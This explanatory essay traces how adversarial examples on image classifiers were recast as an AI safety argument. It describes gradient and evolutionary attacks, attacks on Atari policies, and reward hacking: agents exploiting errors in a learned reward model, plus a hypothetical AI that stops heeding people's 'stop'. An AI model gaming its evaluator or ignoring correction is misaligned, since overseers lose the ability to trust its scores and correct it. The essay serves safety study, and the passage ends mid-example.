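# Adversarial examples as an early AI safety argument about optimizing against learned models

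## Adversarial examples and the search that finds them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, and a model that had labeled the object correctly now mislabels it. Computer scientists first studied such inputs as a puzzle about image recognition and as a security problem. Between 2015 and 2018, several writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems to what their designers intend, applied the idea more broadly. They argued that a strong search for inputs that a learned model scores highly will find inputs that it scores wrongly, whether the model labels photographs or judges an AI system's behavior.

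*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for images with imperceptible changes. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who coined the phrase, later argued for a broader meaning. His lecture summary *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) dropped the requirements that the change be small and that there be an original image to change. He counted his own photo of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, because he had looked for a setting that would confuse the model. He also measured error against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too. The safety argument needs this broader meaning because an AI system in training has no original photograph to stay close to.

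### How an attack works

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn that list into one score per class (the standard ImageNet collection of photographs has a thousand classes). It then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Researchers call the percentage for a class the model's confidence.

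To train a model, the training program takes a labeled picture, say of a banana, and computes how the banana score would change if each weight moved a little. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that raises the banana score, and repeats the process over the whole collection of pictures. Andrej Karpathy's 2015 post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* explains that an attack uses the same calculation to change the picture instead of the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the score of some class would change with each pixel, and nudges the pixels. This requires no new software. An attacker who can see the scores but not the weights can use a slower method, either estimating the gradient by trial or using some other kind of local search.

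Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a minimization problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine. This worked for every network and image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, the classifier AlexNet labeled every altered image an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale where 1 is the full range.

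A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss that training normally reduces, which is large when the model with weights θ does badly on image x with correct label y. The gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is ∇ₓ J. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so η, the change that the attacker adds to the image, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss.

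The most reproduced figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows what the step does to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labeled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a step with ε = 0.007, it labeled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern looks like colored static, and GoogLeNet labeled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. In a separate post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow pointed out that the change is too small to survive in the 8-bit version of the image used for publication.

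The method works on many images besides the panda. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one step with ε = 0.25 made a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassify 89.4% of the images, with average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the error rate was 87.15%.

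### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained these results using linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. If the weights are w and the image is x, the score is w · x. Adding a change η to the image adds w · η to the score. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by increasing inputs with positive weights by ε and decreasing those with negative weights by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, this raises the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same.

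For example, suppose a hypothetical linear model has 150,528 inputs, as many as a 224-by-224 color picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Each input then changes by 0.007.

- If each move matches the sign of its weight, each contributes 0.00007, and 150,528 such contributions shift the score by about 10.5.
- If a coin toss decides each move, most contributions cancel. The typical shift is 0.00007 times the square root of 150,528, which is about 0.03.

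A shift of 10.5 is enormous for a classifier. With the usual conversion for a two-class model, moving the score from −5 to +5.5 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. A shift of 0.03 barely changes it. Coin tosses could in principle produce the damaging pattern, but the chance that they shift the score by even 1 is less than one in 10²⁹⁰. Somebody could test this model with random noise indefinitely and conclude that it was perfectly stable, yet a single step along the gradient would break it. The two perturbations are the same size, and an onlooker could not tell them apart.

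Real networks are not linear, and later researchers disputed whether linearity causes adversarial examples. But the gap between search and chance doesn't depend on the explanation, because Szegedy and colleagues had already measured it. They trained three small networks on MNIST and computed changes to the test images for each one, with an average size of about 0.06. Each network misclassified all the images altered to fool it. Random noise of the same size raised the error rates only from 2.0–2.1% to 2.2–2.6%. When they increased the noise until people could hardly read the digits, another network still classified about half of them correctly.

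So a good score on a test set, even a noisy one, is weak evidence of what a directed search will find. A test set samples inputs from the same source as the training data, while an attacker searches all possible inputs for one the model gets wrong.

Adversarial errors are only partly specific to one network, so a second network would not catch all of the first one's mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data and gave one the images they had computed against the other. The error rate was between 5% and 8%, which is low but above the rate for noise. When they enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, it rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for noise of that size stayed under 3%. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the average of twelve networks, the error rate was 91.1%. Many of the errors, then, are common to models that learned the same task,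 and a search can target a group of networks as easily as a single one.

### Fooling images

All of these attacks start with a real picture and stay near it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) dropped that restriction in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and searched the whole space of images for whatever a classifier scored highest. They found what they called fooling images, which mean nothing to people but which a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence.

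Nguyen and colleagues mainly used artificial evolution. For each class, the program keeps the image that the classifier has assigned to that class with the highest confidence so far. It picks one of these images at random, mutates it, and runs it through the classifier. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for any class, it replaces that image. The program uses the classifier's scores but not its gradient. The researchers represented images in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel mutates independently, which produces something like television static. In the indirect version, a small network generates the picture from a formula, which favors symmetry and repeated patterns.

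On MNIST, both versions reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 200 generations, and none of the images looked like digits. ImageNet was harder for the static-like images, which had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 of the thousand classes reached 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The same classifier's median confidence on real photographs that it labeled correctly was 86.7%, so nobody could have told the patterned fakes from the photographs by confidence alone. Nguyen and colleagues also reached 99.99% by following the gradient upward from a nearly blank image, again with mostly unrecognizable results.

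The patterned images contain recognizable features of their classes. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Once told the label, a viewer can often see what the classifier responded to, and a few of the images resemble their class. Many of the images repeat a motif, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the classifier's confidence fell slightly. They suggested that the classifier had learned the features that separate one class from the others, which are only a small part of what a member of the class looks like. Red stitching works well for telling baseballs from other objects in photographs, so a search that optimizes only the classifier's score will produce the stitching without the ball.

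Nguyen and colleagues' brief comparison with Picbreeder is more telling. Visitors to that website bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, using the same kind of indirect image generator. They had produced recognizable objects, and the ImageNet classifier often labeled these much as the breeders had. The search could therefore have found recognizable images, but when selection used the classifier's scores, evolution mostly produced unrecognizable ones. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable images and had not set out to fool the classifier.

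Fooling images are closer to the safety argument than the panda attack is. The panda attack needs an attacker, a correct starting image, and a limit on how much the attacker may change it. Goodfellow called this kind of contest a "toy game". Researchers use the limit so that they can assume the altered image still deserves its original label without asking a person to check each one. An AI system that learns to get a high score has no such limit and need not have any hostile intent. Like the evolving images, it can go anywhere that scores well, guided only by the score.

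The lesson about search and chance holds near real pictures, but far from them errors are common. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and for 98.35% of them the network assigned some digit a probability above one half, with average confidence of 92.8%. On this evidence they judged evolutionary search to be overkill, at least outside ImageNet. Random noise alone did not let them choose which wrong answer they got, though. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, nearly half of the false positives were "frogs" and none were airplanes. Adding one gradient step to the noise produced the class they wanted about 75% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. This is a problem for a system that maximizes a score, because the region of wrong scores is vast and a little guidance is enough to reach whichever part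 of it scores highest.

Training MNIST classifiers on fooling images did not protect them from new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, retrained the network, and ran evolution again, repeating this up to a fifteenth network. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence of new fooling images dipped in some rounds, to 72.52% at the lowest, but was 99.15% against the last network.

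On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers' explanation was that the network had learned to spot the style of the image generator. When they showed it 70 recognizable Picbreeder images, of a sort it had never seen, it put 45 of them in the new class. Retraining had made the network good at rejecting images from one kind of search, which is useful against that search, but a different search might still have fooled it. The ImageNet result is still a large success and a real exception to the idea that patching never works, and the MNIST result alone would give too bleak a picture.

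### From classifiers to reward

Applying these findings to AI systems that act requires a few more terms. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviors, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts its weights to get more reward. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Developers may then train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how good a behavior or an answer is, and use its predictions as the reward. An overseer is the person, model, or combination of both whose judgment trains or checks the system. An evaluator is whatever scores the thing being optimized, whether a classifier, a reward model or an overseer. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Optimization pressure is how hard a search selects for a high score, measured, for example, by the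 number of candidates it tries.

Some people in the field placed adversarial examples under AI safety early on, though for a modest reason. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), of which Goodfellow was a co-author, presented them as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term, and as proof that even simple algorithms can behave in ways their designers did not intend. That much is hard to dispute. The argument that matters here claims more, and it runs roughly as follows:

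1. A reward model is a learned function from a complicated input to a score, and its training covers only a small part of the possible inputs. Like a classifier, it will have inputs that it scores highly and should not.
2. Reinforcement learning is a search for behavior that the reward model scores highly.
3. Therefore reinforcement learning against a reward model will find the inputs that the model scores wrongly, and more optimization pressure will find more of them.

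The first step has decent support. Goodfellow reported that he and his colleagues could construct adversarial examples for every model they had tested, including simple ones like nearest neighbor, which labels an input by finding the most similar training examples. The second step is true almost by definition.

The third step does not follow from the other two. An input with a wrongly high score can exist without a given search reaching it, or reaching it before it reaches something good. The fooling images are evidence that a search can find such inputs using only scores, without anyone intending harm. But that search could set the content of an image almost freely, whereas training a robot or a chatbot changes its weights, and the system can only produce behavior that those weights generate. Even on images, the version of evolution that produced static-like pictures got stuck at low confidence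 for most ImageNet classes, so the kind of search matters as well as how long it runs. And if one round of retraining could weaken an attack on ImageNet, developers might be able to repair a reward model faster than a system in training can exploit it. The inference from "a classifier has such inputs" to "optimizing against any learned evaluator finds them" therefore depends on whether ordinary training is the kind of search that finds an evaluator's errors, and whether anyone can build an evaluator robust enough to withstand it.

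## The claim that maximizing reward attacks the reward model

Goodfellow gave the most explicit version of the safety argument in a 2017 talk. In an earlier post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, written while he was at Google, he conceded that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. He thought them worth studying anyway, because training on them can make a model more accurate on ordinary inputs, and because someone such as a spammer may produce them on purpose. Those reasons imply little danger for an AI system that nobody is trying to attack. In the safety argument that he and others made, the attacker is instead the optimization that a system's own developers run.

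### The universal engineering machine

Goodfellow (2016) described what he called a universal engineering machine in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, an October guest lecture at Berkeley. An engineer trains a network to predict how well a design will perform, then holds the weights fixed and searches for the design with the highest prediction. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), notes on a Stanford lecture with the same material, gives the example of a network that predicts whether a blueprint would make a fast car. The engineer then optimizes the blueprint. If this worked, it could give us the fastest car, the best graphics chip, the best chair and new drugs.

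Maximizing the output of a learned reward model uses the same calculation that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon, except that the engineer hopes the network is right about the result and the attacker hopes it is wrong. According to Chadha's notes, the calculation had so far produced only unwanted results.

Using a network to find a new invention is difficult because the invention has to differ from the designs in the training data, and networks extrapolate badly. Goodfellow had earlier shown this by adding an adversarial pattern to a photograph of a car at strengths from −10 to 10 and plotting the raw class scores. The scores kept changing in nearly straight lines far from the original photograph, so the network's predictions became extreme.

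Suppose a speed predictor was trained only on cars with 50 to 500 horsepower, and learned that each extra horsepower adds 0.3 km/h. That might be a decent rule for those cars. But if the same car had a 10,000-horsepower engine, the rule would predict that it goes 2,850 km/h faster than it did with 500. A search for the highest prediction will pick that design, or one with an even bigger engine, because the prediction is so inflated. Any engineer would catch this mistake, but in a real predictor with thousands of inputs, the inflated combination might look like an ordinary design.

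Goodfellow concluded in the lecture that "the out-of-domain input problem is a bottleneck for model-based optimization generally". Out-of-domain inputs are those unlike the training data, and model-based optimization is any search for the input that a learned model rates highest. He was claiming that adversarial examples hold back a useful technology. He did not call the problem dangerous, and in car design it mostly isn't, because the engineer builds a prototype, finds that it is slow, and loses some money. But "generally" also covers reinforcement learning against a reward model, where the search is for behavior instead of a blueprint, and there may be no way to test that behavior before it is used.

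### Reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) connected adversarial examples to reward four months before the Berkeley lecture. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. One of its five research problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy route to high reward that defeats the purpose of the reward. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn that reward by closing its eyes.

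"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of reward hacking, and it discusses adversarial examples under the one it calls abstract rewards. The reward for a sophisticated task has to refer to abstract concepts, such as whether the robot has met some conceptual goal. Developers may have to train neural networks to recognize these concepts, and such networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". More broadly, a learned reward function with many inputs may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". One dimension is enough because a maximizer will move in whichever direction increases the reward. The argument is three sentences long and is hedged with "possibly", "can" and "may".

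Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone makes it the target, separately from abstract rewards. In their example, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours the bleach down the drain. It really did use the bleach, so the fault lies in the link between bleach and cleanliness, whereas with abstract rewards a network that was supposed to recognize cleanliness itself gets it wrong. Amodei and colleagues classed feedback loops, another item on their list, as a special case of Goodhart's law, so they were willing to merge categories where they saw a reason to. They kept Goodhart's law and abstract rewards separate, but others soon merged them under names such as Goodhart's curse.

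"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to the later argument in its list of possible remedies. It says that a machine-learning system has, "in some sense", an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system can gain reward by exploiting any flaw in how the reward was specified. The system may be a powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object that cannot respond.

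They suggested making the reward function an agent too. It would look for situations that the system rates as high-reward but a human would label as low-reward. They compared this to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. But the checking agent must be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense". They didn't specify that sense, which makes the proposal hard to judge.

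Amodei and colleagues also proposed borrowing defenses from research on adversarial examples, such as adversarial training, which trains a model on correctly labeled versions of the inputs that fool it. But they warned that these defenses could address only some reward hacking. When the robot closes its eyes, for example, the network correctly classifies a black image as showing no mess, so even a perfectly robust network would still reward the robot.

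Two more of their remedies look weaker in light of what researchers already knew about classifiers:

- Developers could combine several reward functions, which may be harder to hack than one. Amodei and colleagues noted that some bad behavior might fool all of them together. Goodfellow's attack on the average of twelve networks had shown how well that can work on images.
- Developers could train the reward function in advance and then fix it, which stops an agent from influencing what the function learns. The price is that nobody can correct the function afterwards. An agent searching for errors then has a target that never moves.

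Amodei and colleagues were describing possible problems rather than reporting actual failures. They wrote that these problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that developers could fix them along the way without much harm. They expected more trouble as reward functions became more complicated and agents acted over longer periods.

### Attackers outside and inside the system

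OpenAI's post of February 2017 has a section titled "Adversarial examples give us some traction on AI safety". The post describes the hard problem as making sure that reinforcement-learning agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. Unlike such agents, adversarial examples were available for anyone to experiment on. "Some traction" is therefore a modest claim about where to start work, and the post does not claim that an agent would attack its own reward model.

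Their account of why defenses fail is more useful to the safety argument than their section on safety. They pointed out that resisting adversarial examples requires a model to produce good outputs for every possible input, but models usually work well only on the small part of the possible inputs that they encounter. They also considered whether hiding the gradient helps. This matters for reward models because an agent in training typically sees its rewards but not the reward model's gradient, so one might hope that the reward model is protected.

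In the thought experiment, a classifier reports only its top answer, without probabilities. A tiny change to a picture then usually leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker can't tell which changes bring the picture closer to being misclassified. But the classifier still makes every mistake it made before. An attacker can train a substitute model that has a gradient, compute adversarial examples for it, and use them on the original, often successfully. So hiding the gradient makes errors harder to find without removing any. For a reward model, it matters how much harder they become to find, and the thought experiment can't establish that.

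The post did cite evidence about reinforcement learning, mainly from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which Goodfellow co-authored. A policy is the network that chooses an agent's actions. Huang and colleagues used three training algorithms to train policies to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). After training, they used the fast gradient sign method to alter each policy's inputs, pushing it away from the action it would otherwise have selected.

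With ε = 0.001, where 1 is the full range of brightness, the policy's performance fell by half or more in many cases. As with the panda, a change that small is lost in the usual 8-bit image format. In a version of the attack that changed a few pixels by a lot, the best way to make a Pong policy miss was to draw a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on one policy also worked on others trained for the same game, but less well, and even less well if the other policy was trained with a different algorithm.

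The study by Huang and colleagues involves both adversarial examples and reinforcement learning, but it isn't evidence that reward maximizers exploit their reward models. Huang and colleagues tampered with a trained policy's view of the game, which lowered its score. The game itself still computed that score correctly. The safety argument concerns an agent that, without any outside attacker, exploits errors in its reward model during training and so raises its measured reward. Someone could build a policy that withstands every attack in the study and still have a reward model full of errors.

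Gleave, Dennis and colleagues later drew this distinction more clearly in *Adversarial Policies*, a slide deck on attacks against game-playing agents. They listed reasons why adversarial examples matter for safety and called adversaries outside the system the "normal story". The first of the other reasons was adversaries inside the system, with the example that a reinforcement-learning algorithm "optimizing a reward model is an adversary for the reward model!" The remaining reasons were testing, interpretability and "demandingness".

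*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a later essay, uses the term "helper" for a model that developers use to align another system, the main system. It argues that weaknesses in helpers are more worrying than weaknesses in main systems because they can distort the main system's alignment. The essay argues that an aligned main system that outsiders can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix the weakness. A reward model is a helper, while the policies that Huang and colleagues attacked were main systems.

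### Goodfellow's argument in 2017

Goodfellow put the pieces together in December 2017, at a workshop on aligned AI during NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The announcement by the organizers, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, observed that reinforcement-learning agents not uncommonly "hack" the reward functions people give them. Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, argued for a connection to his own field. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument of his slides runs as follows:

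1. To align a system is to have it learn and respect human preferences. A classifier already does a simple version of this, since recognizing objects means modeling "human preferences about how to categorize images".
2. Learned models of this kind fail often under adversarial attack, and they are more confident when they are wrong.
3. Maximizing reward puts the learned models inside a system in the same situation as an adversarial attack does.
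4. A high-level plan for safety fails if the learned models that it relies on are not robust.
5. Therefore, anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first.

The conclusion includes a "probably" and applies only to people who want a guarantee. Goodfellow spent a slide on its "if" because he did not want to imply that alignment was the only or the best way to make AI safe. He argued that people have different values, and some have bad ones. Alignment also requires a model of the human mind, which is a black box, while other approaches could start from a principle such as having little impact or taking only reversible actions. And people manage to live together without being fully aligned. He thought alignment was still worth pursuing for the sake of better products, but that its methods were not, or not yet, reliable enough for safety to depend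 on them.

Most of the argument's originality is in treating a classifier as a model of preferences. Goodfellow described the old technique of altering pictures until a classifier labels them airplanes as maximizing the "model's estimate of human preference for input to be categorized as 'airplane'". Under that description, an adversarial example is a small case of reward hacking. If one accepts this view, researchers had already been working on alignment for decades, and everything they had learned about fooling classifiers counts as evidence about alignment.

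Judging whether a picture shows an airplane is very different from judging whether a plan is a good way to run a hospital, but the difference mostly supports Goodfellow's argument. People agree about airplanes and can easily label pictures of them. If a network trained under those conditions can still be fooled, there is little reason to expect better from one that has to learn from fewer and more disputed judgments.

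The premise about maximizing reward is much less secure, though he stated it most strongly. He wrote that maximizing reward puts the learned parts of a system in "exactly the same situation" as an attack. But an agent often cannot set its reward model's input as freely as an attacker edits a picture, and the slides give little evidence that the two situations are equivalent. The slide about reinforcement learning shows the work of Huang and colleagues, in which the attacker was an outsider. The airplane pictures are a closer match to reward maximization, but a researcher made them by following the gradient, and no agent learned anything.

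An attendee's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, is more careful and easier to defend because it describes only what might happen. The worry there is that an advanced agent "could inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its reward function", and the attendee gave Goodhart's law as the reason.

Goodfellow also considered two possible solutions. Developers could give reinforcement learning more human input, through demonstrations or a reward model trained on people's judgments. He credited this approach with successes, including a simulated robot that OpenAI taught to do a backflip, but asked whether it also made the resulting systems robust. Alternatively, developers could stop maximizing and have a system produce more of what people have liked before, which ought to be easier than finding what they would like best.

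His evidence on that came from GANs, which learn to imitate a collection of pictures. He wrote that the generated spaniels and pizzas were "better than the adversarial panda" but still not a satisfying safety mechanism. One network had apparently learned that cats are furry animals accompanied by floating symbols, presumably because so many online cat pictures have captions. It made this mistake without maximizing anyone's approval. Reducing optimization pressure may avoid the worst errors, but it does not correct what a model has misunderstood about its training data.

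### Why uncertainty may not protect the agent

Several safety proposals at the time relied on the agent recognizing when it was unsure what people wanted, so that it could slow down, ask, or let someone switch it off. Goodfellow replied that models are often much more confident on adversarial examples than on ordinary inputs they handle correctly. For example, GoogLeNet was far more confident in its wrong label for the altered panda image than in its correct label for the original.

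The Future of Life Institute report describes one proposal of this kind, inverse reward design. A designer writes a reward function that works in a training environment without lava, and the agent later encounters lava. Reward functions that avoid lava, ignore it or seek it out would all have produced the same behavior in training, so the agent treats them as equally likely and takes the cautious option. This approach is sensible and worked in toy environments, but the agent has to recognize that the lava is new. If a learned network classifies the lava as ordinary floor with 99% confidence, the agent has no reason to be cautious. The report makes a related point, that the method relies on detecting disagreements between features that agreed during training, which may be much harder in a complex environment.

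Not all adversarial inputs produce high-confidence predictions. A confidence threshold would have blocked most of the static-like fooling images for ImageNet but let through many of the patterned ones.

Penalizing the agent for uncertainty during training creates a further problem. The agent then searches for behavior with high reward and low uncertainty, so it optimizes against the uncertainty estimate as well as the reward model. If a learned model produces that estimate, it will have errors of its own. Uncertainty may still work as a safeguard, but the estimate needs to be robust too.

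### Which inputs matter

The second half of the talk presented two defenses that Goodfellow had worked on with colleagues. Thermometer encoding changes how a network receives its inputs so that it responds less linearly. Ensemble adversarial training uses several models. He reported large improvements. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy under direct attack reached a level that would have been the world's best on unaltered pictures five years earlier. He still saw "a long road ahead".

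Goodfellow then conceded, on his slide about future work, that "adversarial examples in the max-norm ball are not the real problem". The max-norm ball around a picture is the set of all pictures made by changing each of its pixels by at most ε. It contains the panda that GoogLeNet took for a gibbon, and researchers commonly tested their defenses against attacks that stay inside it. For alignment, Goodfellow wanted researchers to formulate the problem in terms of the inputs "that reward-maximizers will visit".

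This is a large concession, but it makes the argument more precise, because a model that is robust to every tiny change to a photograph could still fail on the one strange behavior its agent finds.

Maximizing reward also makes robustness harder to test, because a more capable agent, or the same agent after more training, will visit different inputs. In his 2018 lecture summary, Goodfellow noted that machine-learning research had traditionally assumed independent and identically distributed examples, which roughly means that they all come from the same source and don't affect one another. Test scores are informative under that assumption, but an agent that chooses its behavior according to the reward model's score violates it. A reward model that proved accurate for one agent may therefore not be accurate for a later one. Goodfellow also pointed to early theoretical work suggesting that sufficiently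 accurate models may not be feasible, and asked for a theory of what kinds of robustness are possible.

### How the reward-modeling agenda took up the worry

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, set out a research program that depends on a learned reward model remaining reliable when an agent optimizes against it. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, while a user keeps giving feedback on the agent's behavior.

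Leike and colleagues' program rests on the assumption that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They raised adversarial examples alongside this assumption and called them "relevant but not contradictory" to it. Someone could accept all of Goodfellow's argument from a year earlier and still think the program worth trying, because he was asking what a guarantee of safety would take, while they wanted a "minimal viable product". They wrote that complete trust in a system is neither possible nor necessary, so long as people can say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

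Leike and colleagues distinguished two kinds of reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. In reward gaming, it exploits a mistake in the reward function. They named adversarial inputs as one possible source of gaming, because an agent in a complex enough environment might work out how to craft inputs that trick the reward model. But they also noted that the agent may not be able to give the reward model arbitrary inputs, and has to find a way to bring about the right observations in its environment. Goodfellow's slides don't mention this limit.

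How much this limit helps depends on the task. A robot that could fool its reward model only with a precise pattern of colored static would have to arrange real objects so that a camera recorded that pattern, which may be impossible. A system that writes text for a reward model to score is much less constrained, because its output is the reward model's input.

Gleave and colleagues tested something close to this in simulated two-player games. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversary against a fixed opponent, and the adversary could affect what its opponent saw only by moving its own body. In a game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, a normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial one won 86%. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the adversary won only 1% of the time, so its wins had depended on what the runner saw. In sumo wrestling,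 though, the adversary won 63% of the time, while a normal opponent won 71%. The opponents under attack were also policies, not reward models, but having to produce adversarial inputs through movement is evidently not much of an obstacle in some environments.

Leike and colleagues reproduced more direct evidence from experiments on Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose, while its real score in the game plummeted. This is the pattern the safety argument predicts, and it arose in ordinary training with no outside attacker. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent found something like the panda picture or the reward model was simply wrong about situations absent from its training data, but in both cases the user gets an agent that plays badly.

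The claim also counts against trying to prevent gaming by fixing the reward function in advance. Leike and colleagues recommended continuing to collect feedback while the agent learns. The user can then spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model, which also gets training data from the situations the agent actually visits. They listed Atari games, simple grid worlds and simulated movement tasks among the successes of reinforcement learning from a learned reward. These results are encouraging, but they come from settings where mistakes do no harm and the program can always start again.

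For cases where feedback comes too late, they considered changing the reward model itself, which has the same problem as the universal engineering machine. Modern networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the estimated reward approaches plus or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme. They suggested that reward models might need a different design. They also wanted reward models to express uncertainty, so that an agent could defer to a person in unfamiliar situations, but judged that deep learning could not yet produce uncertainty estimates reliable enough for this.

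Adversarial training was the most effective defense for classifiers that Leike and colleagues knew of. For reward models, they proposed training agents to look for weaknesses. The user would review what these agents found and add it to the training data. They did not claim that this would settle whether developers can overcome reward gaming in practice, a question they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also warned that adversarial training, even if it works, might require more human feedback than developers can obtain.

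## The claim that adversarial examples are a case of Goodhart's law

Amodei and colleagues listed faulty learned rewards and Goodhart's law as separate sources of reward hacking. Writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe, tended to treat them as one phenomenon. In their view, any strong search for a high score selects for errors in the score, and adversarial examples are a case of this in image classifiers. A better classifier would make fewer errors, but a stronger search would find the ones that remain. If that is right, robustness research can reduce the danger but not eliminate it, and developers also have to limit the search.

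### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the selection effect in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The name combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis. If V is what people truly value and U is the proxy that an AI system maximizes, Goodhart's Curse is the system's tendency to end up in places where U is higher than V.

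The optimizer's curse generalizes a problem in auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an estimate that is typically off by $2 in either direction. No bidder is biased, but the winner has probably bid too much, because bidders who overestimate the item are more likely to win. Similarly, someone who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated that action's value.

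The problem gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is unbiased. Choosing at random would yield −5 on average, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. On average, they will expect about 100 and get about −17.

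Here the search does worse than chance because the estimates are noisiest where the actions are worst. Learned models may well have the same pattern of errors. They predict worst on inputs unlike their training data, and for an image classifier nearly all such inputs are meaningless.

Yudkowsky argued that the curse grows with the number of options. It also applies to searches that never list their options, such as gradient ascent, because each step follows U, including its errors. The standard remedy is to discount high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. This would work in the example, since anyone who knew about the standard deviation of 100 would discount those five estimates heavily. But it requires accurate estimates of the noise and of what actions are usually worth, and a wide enough search will find the mistakes in those too.

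Yudkowsky illustrated Goodhart's law with bank regulation. If regulators require banks to hold a certain level of capital reserves, accountants will rearrange the balance sheet until it legally shows that level, and the figure will become a less reliable sign of whether the bank is sound. The accountants do this deliberately, but Yudkowsky argued that an AI system could produce the same result without meaning to. It need not know what V is or want to get around it, because U is unusually likely to be wrong where its value is very high.

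He also considered having the system treat U as an uncertain estimate of some target that the developers define. In his example, they define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence about the target. Later it scans a brain, learns everything the definition requires, and concludes that it should feed people heroin, because that is what brains most want. It no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as evidence. The definition was bad from the beginning, but people were protected from it as long as the system knew too little to ignore their protests. Making the system more accurate would not help, because it already understands its target perfectly.

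### When a search for errors still helps

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. He credited Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, with a case in which maximizing the proxy remains the best policy. If the proxy and the true value are correlated and jointly normal, the candidate with the highest proxy will be worse than its proxy suggests, but it will probably still be very good.

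For example, let V and the error be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let U be their sum. Suppose we draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest U.

- U has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's U is about 4.6.
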